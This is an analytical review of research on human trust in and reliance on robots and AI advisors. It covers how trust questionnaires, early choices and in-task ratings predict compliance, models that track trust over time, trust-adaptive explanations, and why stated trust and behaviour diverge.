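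Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, offer a possible explanation based on the cadets' choices at each building. In the first mission, every cadet ignored the robot at least once, and 72 cadets produced 55 different sequences of choices. By the sixth mission, 62 cadets produced only 17. The cadets seem to have spent the first mission experimenting, so those early choices may have revealed little about how they would behave once they understood the task.

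If so, their very first choice should not have predicted later compliance either, but it did. With only 49 cadets and a P value of 0.017, chance may have produced or exaggerated that result.

In the third experiment, the robot made its first mistake at the sixth building. People who followed its next recommendation complied 18.7 points more over the remaining 38 buildings than those who ignored it. Together with treatment, this choice explained 22.0% of the variation in later compliance, almost as much as average compliance over the first seven buildings (22.3%).

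The choice after the mistake may be informative because it shows how a person reacts to an error, or because by the seventh building people had had more time to settle into a way of working. Comparing that choice with the one just before the mistake would help separate these explanations.

The same research team had already compared a trust inventory with a behavioural measure in 2022, using a single reconnaissance mission. They concluded that the behavioural measure better predicted both compliance and mission success. But Gurney and colleagues cite that work as a source for their third dataset, so it is not independent confirmation. They also warn against reading much into predictions of success, since following a robot that is usually right usually leads to success.

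### How much a first choice reveals

A person's first choice is still only a rough guide to their later compliance. If two people work with the same version of the robot and only one follows its first recommendation, the chance that this person later complies more than the other is about 66% in the first dataset, 73% among the cadets and 67% in the third dataset, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using the choice after the first mistake raises the figure for the third dataset to about 77%. These estimates assume that later compliance follows a bell curve.

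After allowing for treatment, the links between first choice and later compliance in the three datasets are equivalent to correlations of about 0.23, 0.35 and 0.30. These are higher than the average of 0.15 between trust questionnaires and reliance in Patton's review, but no higher than the 0.35 for trust in specific health advice. Even with both predictors, the models leave more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained in the first dataset and more than 80% in the other two.

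These figures also measure how well the models fit the people whose data the researchers used to build them. A robot would have to predict the behaviour of someone new, and models are usually less accurate for new people. Fitting the models to some participants and testing them on the rest would show how much accuracy drops.

### An uneven contest

The inventory was at a disadvantage because its questions are about other people, not robots. Its creators checked it against shoppers' stated intentions rather than their behavior, and Gurney and colleagues found no publication that had validated it for work with AI. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence against questionnaires about the robot itself.

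*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017), from the same research group, analysed such a questionnaire from 105 online participants who worked with the faulty robot. The group sizes suggest that they were the faulty-robot half of the first experiment. Participants rated their trust in the robot's ability after each mission. In both the second and third missions, those who followed the robot's first recommendation had reported significantly more trust just beforehand than those who did not.

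The published test statistics imply correlations of about 0.36 and 0.31 between a trust rating and the choice that came next. These are about as high as the correlations between first choices and later compliance, although each rating is used to predict only one choice instead of an average over many. Each rating came before the choice it was used to predict, so people could not have given it to justify that choice.

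Part of the link may come from differences between versions of the robot, as in the earlier example of the two pooled groups. Two of the four kinds of explanation produced much higher trust, and the analysis did not adjust for which kind participants received. A fairer comparison would use the first dataset to predict compliance in the second and third missions from treatment, first-mission compliance and the trust rating given after the first mission.

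The first choice also had the advantage of being the same kind of act as the behaviour it predicts. Anything that affects one decision about the gear is likely to affect the next, even if it has nothing to do with trust. Impatience may be one such influence. In the cadets' second mission, the robot declared 14 of the 15 buildings safe, so someone who skipped the gear only because they disliked waiting for it would seem very compliant. Pynadath and colleagues found three cadets who did not wear the gear in any mission, and suggest that they cared more about the real wait than about the time penalty in the game.

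Researchers could test this explanation by analyzing responses to "safe" and "danger" reports separately. If the first choice reflects trust, people who follow a "safe" report at the first building should later follow both kinds of report more often than others do. If it reflects impatience, they should follow "safe" reports more often than others do but "danger" reports less often.

The cause matters if the robot is meant to change its teammate's behaviour, as Gurney and colleagues hope, though it may not if the robot only needs to predict that behaviour. A better explanation might persuade someone who doubts the robot's sensors, but it would probably do little for someone who can't be bothered to put on the gear.

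### Why high compliance is not overreliance

The outcome in all these models is how often people followed the robot, which was usually the right choice. In the first experiment, people whose robot never made a mistake could not overrely on it. In the third, following the recommendation after the first mistake was associated with following about seven more of the remaining 38. Only four of those 38 were wrong, so at least three of the extra seven were correct.

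The four most common patterns of behaviour in the cadets' second mission show how little we can learn about mistakes from a compliance score. The times are calculated from the game's penalties.

| Pattern | Cadets | Recommendations followed | Deaths | Time lost to gear and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed every recommendation | 11 | 15 of 15 | 3 | 9 min 40 s |
| Never wore the gear | 5 | 14 of 15 | 4 | 12 min |
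| Ignored only the wrong recommendations | 8 | 12 of 15 | 0 | 2 min 40 s |
| Ignored the robot whenever it was less than 90% confident | 6 | 11 of 15 | 1 | 5 min |

The cadets who never wore the gear scored 93% for compliance, although they apparently paid no attention to the robot. Those who made no mistakes scored 80%, close to the 73% scored by those who ignored one correct warning and died once.

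Explanations changed compliance in opposite directions in two of the experiments but improved decisions in both. Among online participants with the faulty robot, Wang and colleagues found that compliance averaged 74.2% when the robot gave no explanation and 84.6% when it stated its confidence. Correct decisions rose from 71.9% to 91.9%. Because the robot was wrong about 20% of the time, these averages imply that participants followed about 79% of its correct recommendations and 56% of its wrong ones when it gave no explanation. When it stated its confidence, they followed about 98% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so overreliance, counted as wrong recommendations followed, fell even though compliance rose.

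Among the cadets, compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9% when the robot stated its confidence, and correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%. Although the cadets followed the robot less often, their reported trust in its ability rose from 2.99 to 5.07 out of 7.

Wang and colleagues say that the cadets who received no explanations "over-trusted" the robot, because they followed it 89.3% of the time and it was right only 80% of the time. Comparing these rates is not a good test of over-trust, because the cadets reported little trust in this robot, and because someone who follows a robot exactly as often as it is right can still follow its wrong recommendations.

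The penalties also made following the robot more reasonable than it looks. By the threshold explained earlier, spending 40 seconds on the gear to avoid a three-minute penalty saved time on average only if the chance of danger was above 22%. In the second mission, three of the 14 "safe" reports were wrong, or 21%. A cadet who couldn't tell which three were wrong would have lost about as much time by following every "safe" report as by wearing the gear after every one. Many cadets may have followed a robot they distrusted because they had no better option.

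The robots that stated their confidence gave cadets a better option. In the second mission, they stated 63% confidence in their three wrong "safe" reports, which meant a 37% chance of danger, and at least 86% in every other report. A cadet who went in without the gear after a 63% report was overrelying by the stricter definition, because the available evidence called for a different choice.

These experiments could therefore show whether early behaviour predicts overreliance if the analysis replaced overall compliance with separate measures of how often each person followed wrong recommendations and how often they followed correct ones. An early choice that predicted both equally well would identify people who follow the robot in general. To identify people who overrely, an early choice would have to predict who follows more of the wrong recommendations among people who follow the correct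 ones equally often.

The cadet data suit this analysis best. Each cadet who finished received 12 wrong recommendations from robots that stated their confidence. The third experiment had only five mistakes, two of them deadly, which is too few to measure any one person's overreliance well.

Researchers should test questionnaires about the robot in the same way, ideally with ratings taken throughout the task. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), people searched 100 houses with an imperfect drone, rated their trust after every house and could earn a bonus for good performance. With data like these, researchers could compare how well the latest trust rating and the latest choice predict whether a person will follow the next wrong recommendation.

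## Trust measured during the task, and models that track it

A person's trust in a system can change several times in an hour, so a rating given just before a decision may predict that decision when a general questionnaire does not. In the reconnaissance missions, a rating given after the sixth building could reflect a mistake the robot made there, unlike answers to the Disposition to Trust Inventory.

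A questionnaire given only at the end of a task can't show how trust changed during it. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that this may be enough for a system that errs at a constant rate, but not for a robot whose performance varies. They describe an experiment in which a robot became unreliable for part of a course. Trust measured at the end had fallen most when the errors came in the middle or last part. In an early study by Lee and Moray, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials with a continuing fault, then gradually recovered although the fault remained.

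### Thirty decisions in a row

In *Adjust for Trust*, a 2026 conference paper, Srinivasan and Thomason collected a trust rating after every decision. Each participant worked through 30 multiple-choice problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw an AI's answer and confidence level, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. The researchers compared each rating with the participant's choice on the next problem, but only when the participant's first answer to that problem differed from the AI's.

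Twenty doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, choosing among four conditions. Two groups of 30 people with university degrees answered science questions with two options. For the doctors and one science group, the simulated AI was right 71% of the time and its stated confidence matched its accuracy. For the other science group, it was right 64% of the time and its stated confidence was too high.

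Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The science groups showed a similar pattern. Across the three groups, trust's correlation with overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, and its correlation with underreliance from −0.74 to −0.90. Averaging at each level of trust probably inflates both these correlations and the study's switch-rate correlations.

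The paper gives a P value below 0.001 for every correlation. But with only 11 possible levels of trust, a correlation of 0.50 would normally have a P value of about 0.12. The published values presumably come from treating each decision as an independent observation, although one person could contribute up to 29 decisions.

The design still avoids two problems that affected earlier studies. Each rating came before the choice, and differences in advice quality can't explain much of the link between the two. In Kopka and colleagues' health-advice experiment, sensible advice could have raised both trust and switching. Here, the researchers randomized whether each of the AI's answers was correct, so a high rating after one problem didn't predict the quality of the advice on the next.

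For the same reason, trust should have had little effect on the doctors' choices, at least once they had learned that the AI's stated confidence was accurate. The doctors were right 74% of the time without help. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's and they were equally good at every case, a typical doctor should have accepted the AI's diagnosis whenever its stated confidence was above 74%, even if the AI had been wrong on the previous case.

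Srinivasan and Thomason also checked whether rating trust changed how people behaved. On the science questions, people who gave ratings switched in 48.6% of disagreements, compared with 49.9% for people who gave none. These similar rates suggest that giving ratings had little effect on average, but some people may have switched more to match a high rating and others less to match a low one. That would strengthen the link between trust and switching without changing the average.

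### Differences between people and changes within a person

The analysis pooled all the decisions in each group, so it can't show whether a change in one person's trust came with a change in that person's behaviour. Suppose one doctor rates their trust at 9 after every case and accepts half of the AI's wrong diagnoses, while another always rates it at 3 and accepts a tenth of them. The pooled data would show far more overreliance when trust is high, even though neither doctor's trust changed. The data could look the same if all the doctors were alike and each trusted the AI more, and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses, after it had done well for a while.

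In the first case, the ratings can be used to identify which doctors need help, and in the second, when any doctor needs it. Researchers could separate the two by subtracting each person's average rating from their individual ratings, then checking whether people switch more than usual when their trust is above their own average. In the reconnaissance missions, first choices predicted later compliance, which suggests that lasting differences between people explain at least part of the pattern.

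### Estimating trust from successes and failures

Busy operators can't stop after every decision to rate their trust. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore estimate it from the robot's record, with only occasional ratings. Their model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones, and its estimate is

trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

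This is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The curve narrows as these totals grow. The amounts added and the starting totals differ from person to person.

Suppose someone starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, and a failure counts three times as much as a success:

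| Experience | *a* | *b* | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| One success | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| One failure instead | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Six successes after that failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

It takes six successes to make up for one failure. The same failure matters much less to someone with more experience. With totals of 40 and 20, trust would fall only from 0.67 to 0.63. This is how the model reproduces the finding that trust settles over time.

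Trust can settle at a level that differs from the robot's reliability. With a robot that is right 80% of the time, this person's trust would approach 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 3), or 0.57, because each failure counts three times as much as a success. It would approach 0.80 only if successes and failures counted equally.

Even with equal weights, a failure can change trust more than a success does. Starting from 4 and 2, a success would raise trust by 0.05 and a failure would lower it by 0.10, because trust that is already high has less room to rise. A sharp fall after an error therefore does not by itself show that a person gives errors extra weight. But when Guo and Yang fitted the model to people's ratings, failures did count more than successes for most people.

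The ratings came from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, with help from an imperfect detector. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical values from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using the person's first ten ratings and one more every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

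These errors are small, but most people's ratings changed little after the early trials, so repeating a person's last rating might have worked almost as well. Guo and Yang don't report that comparison. The model also fit some participants poorly. Four almost always reported very low trust, and others' ratings went up and down more than the model could track.

Guo and Yang tested whether the model predicted ratings, but not whether it predicted reliance. An estimate of 0.67 doesn't mean a person will follow 67% of the advice. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* uses the same kind of estimate for a drone that gives advice, but needs a separate rule for when people accept a recommendation. If that rule is wrong, the predictions of behaviour will be bad even if the estimate of trust is perfect.

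### Takeovers as evidence of trust

A model can also infer trust from people's behavior. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes one such model, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo). In the main study, people supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries, and could take over the steering at any time.

OPTIMo treats trust as hidden and calculates a probability for each of 300 possible levels. Every three seconds, it shifts these probabilities towards higher or lower trust according to how well the drone is doing. If the supervisor then takes over, the model raises the probability of trust levels at which a takeover was likely, and if not, it lowers them. It uses occasional trust ratings in the same way, along with button presses that report whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

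In Xu's model of one participant, for example, predicted trust rose by 0.0064 every three seconds while the drone performed well and dropped by 0.0118 when it began to fail. With trust steady at 0.80, the chance of a takeover was 99.6%. By the same formula, it would be only about 9% at 0.85. If the model started with these two levels equally likely, a takeover would raise the probability of the lower level to 92%, while three seconds without one would reduce it to less than 1%.

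People sometimes take over for reasons other than low trust. OPTIMo allows for supervisors who take over only to steer the drone towards a new boundary. Whether people intervene also depends on the possible damage. In an example from Chen et al. (2019), a person with little trust in a robot stops it from moving a wine glass. The same person might let it move a plastic cup, and a model that inferred trust from the cup alone would overestimate it.

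Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 robotics researchers, fitting it to each person's first five sessions and predicting their trust in the other five. Its typical error in predicting post-session trust ratings was 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. The best older model had an error of 0.14, but it used a measure of the drone's performance that would not normally be available in a real task. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, though five ratings per person is very few for such a test.

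The error of 0.139 in Guo and Yang's comparison is also for OPTIMo, but they removed takeovers from its inputs so that every model would use the same information. Their result therefore shows that the Beta model estimates trust better from a robot's record, but it doesn't show that the Beta model would beat OPTIMo as Xu designed it.

Unlike Guo and Yang, Xu also tested predictions of behaviour, withholding the takeovers from the model for that test. In 72% of the three-second periods for the participant described above, the model correctly predicted whether a takeover would occur. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess, such as that the supervisor would never take over, would have been right.

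Xu's participants went through the same scenes twice, which gives some evidence about changes within a person. Their trust ratings were noticeably different the second time, but they took over from the drone about as often, so their reliance did not detectably change. The scenes may have left them little choice, since anyone supervising a drone would have to step in when it lost the coastline.

### Predicting choices without trust ratings

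A model may not need trust ratings to predict reliance. Pynadath and colleagues took a step in this direction with a method that finds the earlier teammates who behaved most like a new one and uses their questionnaire answers to estimate what the new person believes. In 2019, Pynadath, Wang and Kamireddy proposed a Markov method for predicting the behaviour itself.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, cite that method among earlier attempts to predict when people will rely on AI, and develop a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a person is always in one of three unobserved states, and estimates the starting state from the person's background and the first task. The chance of moving between states depends on the current task and on whether the last recommendation was right and the person accepted it. The model also estimates the chance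 that a person in each state will accept the next recommendation.

The researchers tested the model on 245 people who judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 20 profiles with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them, and learned after each one whether their own answer was right. A correct answer gained 10 points and a wrong one lost either 5 or 20. The researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone.

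The model predicted individual choices better than five alternatives, including standard machine-learning methods and a model in which people weigh costs and benefits. Another of the five was adapted from *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions*, which describes trust as a function of experience, cumulative trust and a bias in people's expectations. This adapted model sometimes matched the behaviour of the whole group but was significantly worse at predicting individuals.

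Li and colleagues call the three states low, medium and high trust. People in the high-trust state who accepted a recommendation were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the recommendation was right than if it was wrong. People also changed state less often when mistakes had worse consequences.

Participants in this experiment did not rate their trust. The researchers named the states by how often people accepted the AI's advice while in them, so "high trust" means only a strong tendency to accept it. Participants also gave no answer of their own before seeing the AI's, so accepting a recommendation here means that their final answer agreed with the AI's, not that they switched to it.

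| Model | What it uses | What its predictions were tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model (Guo and Yang) | The robot's successes and failures, occasional ratings | Trust ratings |
| OPTIMo (Xu) | The robot's performance, takeovers, button presses, occasional ratings | Trust ratings, button presses and takeovers |
| Hidden Markov model (Li and colleagues) | Personal background, the task, earlier choices and their results | Choices to accept or reject advice |

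None of these tests separated wrong recommendations from right ones, so none shows that a model can identify overreliance.

### Changing the help when trust is high or low

Srinivasan and Thomason used participants' trust ratings to decide when to give them extra help. In one experiment, one group received an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their last rating was 4 or lower. A second group always received an explanation, and a third never did. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

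Showing the explanations at moments of low trust reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. It reduced total inappropriate reliance (the sum of the underreliance and overreliance rates) by 9% to 38%. The largest improvements came with the overconfident AI. Explanations that appeared every time were less useful, and on the diagnosis task they made decisions worse.

Another experiment did the reverse. When people's last rating was 9 or 10, they saw reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, and total inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%.

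The researchers also tried delays without explanations. On the science questions, making people wait ten seconds and asking them to consider the advice carefully reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before its answer appeared did not help.

A delay may also account for some of the benefit of supporting explanations in the first experiment, because people who received one had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. No low-trust group had to wait that long after seeing the advice without also getting an explanation.

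Another test used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each group. The model gave supporting explanations when participants' trust was low, and when trust was high it gave reasons for the other answer if it could.

| | No change in help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
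| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The results are promising, but the percentages are uncertain. The extra help could change people's trust, so the groups may have differed in who reported low or high trust later in the task. Also, when the researchers calculated rates for each person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough disagreements at moments of low or high trust.

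The experiments also don't show that the timing had to depend on trust, because adapted help was both rarer than constant help and timed differently. A comparison group given the same number of explanations at random moments would show whether the trust ratings made the difference.

Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a concern when an AI is much more accurate than its user. Other researchers focus on restoring trust that a robot has lost. When OPTIMo detects a fall in trust, Xu's robot slows down and steers more smoothly until trust recovers. Mangalindan, Srivastava and Kandikonda (2025) model how a robot's responses, including explanations and denials, affect trust after it has failed to deliver medicine properly. If the failure revealed a lasting fault, such as the reconnaissance robot's broken camera, the loss of trust may be justified, and restoring trust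 could increase overreliance.

### Whether a system can do without the ratings

The help in these experiments depended on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a system could estimate trust without asking. One method used the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, and another compared the AI's overall accuracy with the accuracy of the person's first answers. Two more gave greater weight to recent results, and a fifth used a regression to estimate how much trust changed after each problem. They developed these methods on sessions from 45 people and tested them on sessions from 30 others.

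The estimates were too inaccurate to replace the ratings. They correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51, and they were poor at detecting low-trust moments, when help might be useful. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of these moments found with the share of detections that are correct, were 0.50 at best. A method would score 0.50 if, for example, it found half of the low-trust moments and half of its detections were false.

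This is consistent with Guo and Yang's small errors, because their model received a new rating from each person every ten trials. Most real systems would also lack the other information these methods need. A system can't use its own mistakes to estimate trust until they have been detected, and if it could detect a mistake while giving advice, it could correct the advice.

These estimates failed, which is consistent with the success of early choices in the reconnaissance missions. Three of the five methods use only the AI's record, so they give the same estimate for everyone who has seen the same advice. They can't distinguish people who forgive an error from those who stop following the advice or those who were sceptical from the start. A person's first choice can reveal such differences immediately, although it may also reflect other things, such as self-confidence.

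A system without ratings would therefore probably predict reliance better if it also used the person's earlier choices, as Li and colleagues' model does. The first choice alone can help identify who is likely to follow advice, but it can't show when that person's trust has become too high or too low, because it stays the same whatever happens afterwards.

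## Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

People may leave a system they trust switched off, or follow one they distrust. Researchers have suggested several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same decision. Identifying which ones apply matters because raising an operator's trust will change little if the operator ignores a system out of confidence in their own skill, or follows it because there is no time to do anything else.

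### Confidence in oneself

People deciding whether to use a system can often do the job themselves instead. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an automatic controller at 6 out of 10. One rates their own skill at 8 and works by hand, while the other rates theirs at 4 and switches the controller on. Both would get the same score on a trust questionnaire, even though only one of them uses the controller.

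John Lee and Neville Moray tested this idea in a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes the experiments behind their 1994 paper. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. These figures aren't comparable with the 2% in Patton's review, because the model followed the same operators from trial to trial. Lee and See note that reliance had inertia, so some of the model's fit probably came from operators carrying on as before.

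Patton tested the idea on larger groups in three experiments. In the first, students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching package codes. An alert that was 86% reliable could signal when to dispatch. In the other two, people had to identify a hostile ship on a screen by its movements, and an aid could highlight suspect ships. In all three experiments, participants tried the task with and without the automated aid, then chose whether to turn it on.

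| | Experiment 1 (150 students) | Experiment 2 (50 people online) | Experiment 3 (86 people online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and use | Lower trust among those who never used the alert, no difference among the rest | Correlation of 0.25, not significant | Correlation of 0.12 |
| Self-confidence and use | The more confident used it less | Not reported | Correlation of −0.28 |
| Trust minus self-confidence, and use | Stronger link than for either alone | Correlation of 0.27, not significant | Correlation of 0.32 |

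The best evidence comes from 41 people in the third experiment who worked with two ships and then with 15. They switched the aid on in 45% of trials with two ships and in at least 70% with 15. Their average trust in it barely changed (3.20 and 3.21), but their confidence in themselves fell from 3.31 to 2.43.

The other results are less clear. In the second experiment, subtracting self-confidence from trust hardly improved on trust alone. In the third, self-confidence alone did nearly as well as that difference. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have reported low confidence because they had just asked for help.

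Self-confidence can have this effect even when it is inaccurate. In the second experiment, people who did badly without the aid were no more likely than others to switch it on (correlation 0.007), although it raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%. Lee and See describe a study in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that performed as well as they did.

Even if people do weigh their trust in the AI against their confidence in themselves, that can't explain the whole gap between trust and behaviour. If use depended only on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied equally and independently, trust alone would still correlate with use at 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.7.

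Two findings count against self-confidence as a general explanation. In Patton's first experiment, students who had done the task by hand first used the alert more than those who had started with it, although the gap between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups. Patton also cites a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which self-confidence had no effect on how people responded to an aid that was always on. Self-confidence may matter more when people decide whether to switch a system on than when they decide whether to believe it. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving people false feedback about their performance to raise or lower their self-confidence. If people's use of the system didn't change, that would be evidence against the explanation.

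### Workload and effort

More ships also meant more work, and an overloaded person may hand over a task because they can't keep up, whatever they think of the system. In Patton's third experiment, the number of ships still predicted use after allowing for self-confidence, but trust no longer did.

In a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues, which Patton reviews, people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, yet they also spent less time looking at the task it was handling. People normally watch a system more closely when they distrust it, but here they apparently had no attention to spare.

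Lee and See describe a similar pattern in monitoring. People whose only job was to watch an automated system noticed almost all its failures, while people with several other tasks, including highly experienced pilots, missed many. Lee and See suggest that excessive trust may explain the missed failures. But people can also miss a failure because they are looking at something else, which may be sensible if failures are rare and the other tasks are urgent.

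Effort can also reduce reliance, as when an operator trusts a controller but finds it too much trouble to switch on. Extra work doesn't always change behaviour, though. When Patton made the package-matching task harder in the first experiment, students did worse at both tasks, but they used the truck alert about as often (60% and 55% in the two conditions) and their confidence in dispatching trucks hardly changed. They may not have noticed how much the second task was hurting their performance. Patton found only three earlier studies that had successfully varied workload while measuring both trust and reliance, and their results were inconsistent.

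In Patton's third experiment, trust predicted use of the system best when people had the most to do. The correlation between trust and use was −0.21 with two ships, 0.16 with 15 and 0.31 with 28. This is the reverse of what we would expect if workload forced people to rely on the system. The difference between the two-ship and 28-ship correlations is unlikely to be chance (P is about 0.02), although it is only one of many comparisons that the data allow. The task limited moves but apparently had no deadline, so it tested difficulty more than time pressure. Time pressure could still weaken the link between trust and use, and may have done so for the Army aviators who handled four tasks at once, but that study was too small to tell. An experiment that gave people the same advice with and without a deadline would settle the question. If trust predicted their choices equally well in both conditions,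 time pressure could not be the reason that trust and behaviour diverge.

### Authority, privacy and having no alternative

People can also follow a machine for reasons unrelated to how good it is. Most studies ask participants whether they trusted the robot, which invites them to give trust as their reason. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, instead asked people why they would do what an unfamiliar robot told them. In one scenario, a fire alarm sounds and the robot tells the person to follow the robot. In the others, it asks for identification or tells the person to unplug another robot's internet cable.

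In one of three studies by Weerawardhana and colleagues, 94% of the 50 participants said they would follow the robot in the fire, 26% said they would hand over their identification and 32% said they would unplug the cable. Their reasons for following the robot often had little to do with trust. One person wrote that "my only option is to follow", and another would rather take the chance that the robot belonged to the organisation than stay in a burning building. The researchers conclude that a fire is a poor test of trust, because people who see no alternative aren't really choosing. The same objection applies to the staged evacuation in which everyone followed the robot.

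Authority made some difference. When participants learned that a specialist such as a security guard had sent the robot, agreement rose from 26% to 38% for the identification and from 32% to 44% for the cable, six more people in each case. In another of the studies, which used videos, some participants invented a reassuring purpose for the robot, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be there. Participants also preferred a friendly voice for the less urgent requests.

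These answers show which reasons people readily give, but not how they would behave. In the video study, 66% to 88% said they would unplug the cable, depending on which robot asked, compared with 32% in the later study. These differences suggest that stated compliance depends heavily on who the participants are and how researchers present the scene. Weerawardhana and colleagues also didn't measure trust, so nobody knows how many of those who said they would comply distrusted the robot.

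Social pressure can also lead people to rely on a machine rather than a person they trust more. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent, whereas they could use AI privately and at any time. One student, who knew that AI made mistakes, admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

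Pal and colleagues call this a systematic dissociation between trust and reliance, but eight people's accounts of their own habits are weak evidence for that claim. The study also compares two sources of help, so it doesn't show whether students who trust AI more also use it more. And students can ask a chatbot a question without believing the answer. The student who used AI too much also mentioned being able to check it privately, which is a sensible way to use a source one doubts.

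*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) provides more direct evidence that social concerns weaken the link between trust and behaviour. Participants could hand control of a simulated plant to automation or to what they believed was another person. Trust was more closely related to this decision when the partner was presented as automation. According to Lee and See, the supposed person was the same automatic controller, and participants' willingness to delegate to it also depended on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to others.

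Blame avoidance is less well supported than the other social motives. Pal and colleagues cite research in legal and organisational settings in which reliance varied more with pressure to account for one's decisions than with measured trust. But people who follow a system to avoid blame have little reason to admit it in an interview. An experiment could test this motive by varying whether participants are held accountable for rejecting the advice. If that made no difference to how often they followed advice they distrusted, blame avoidance would be an unlikely cause.

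Social motives are clearly not always important, since politeness could explain little of the switching in the simulated drone task.

### General attitudes and specific acts

Long before psychologists studied trust in machines, they found that people's attitudes often predicted their behaviour poorly. In 1977 Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that researchers were often comparing attitudes and acts that didn't match. A question predicts an act better when both concern the same action, target, setting and time. Someone's attitude to religion, for example, is a poor guide to whether they will attend a particular service next Sunday. The questions in the Disposition to Trust Inventory were about people in general, so they were just as bad a match for a decision about one robot's advice at one building.

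Trust can be specific to one machine. Lee and See report that when one automatic controller in a plant developed a fault, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. An average trust rating for the whole plant would be a poor guide to which controller they would switch off. People's general attitudes to automation can even suggest the opposite of how they behave. In a 1993 study that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 19% for low scorers.

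In the health-advice experiment described earlier, questions about the particular advice predicted switching better than general questions did. This fits the matching principle, though the difference could be due to chance. If a larger study found that specific questions predicted specific choices no better than general questions did, the mismatch between general questions and specific choices would not explain the weak correlations.

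A general attitude should predict a person's average behaviour over many occasions better than it predicts any single act, because the peculiarities of each occasion partly cancel out. If a general attitude correlates at 0.15 with each decision, and the decisions correlate at 0.2 with one another, the attitude correlates at about 0.31 with the average of 20 decisions. Consistent with this, each operator in Lee's third experiment had a lasting bias towards or away from the automatic controllers, and these biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes to automation.

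Matching the question more closely to the behaviour has a limit. The closest match, "Will you follow this advice now?", may predict behaviour very well, but it measures an intention and can't show whether that intention came from trust, haste or obedience.

### Trust as one step in a chain

Trust can influence behaviour but correlate only weakly with it. When a system becomes more reliable, people may trust it more and therefore follow its recommendations more often. Statisticians call trust a mediator here because part of reliability's effect on behaviour occurs through trust.

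*The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* (2015) tested whether trust explains how a system's characteristics affect people's responses to it. In the study, 44 people flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session so that the rating would come before some of the behaviour. Trust partly explained the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system. It did not explain the effect of reliability on how quickly they responded, or any effect of the system's tendency towards false alarms or misses.

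In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) extended the theory by proposing that trust can mediate between a system's reliability and people's behaviour only when people clearly have a choice and relying on the system carries some risk. Someone with no alternative will do the same thing at any level of trust. Patton lists this experiment among three whose results suggest that trust mediates in this way.

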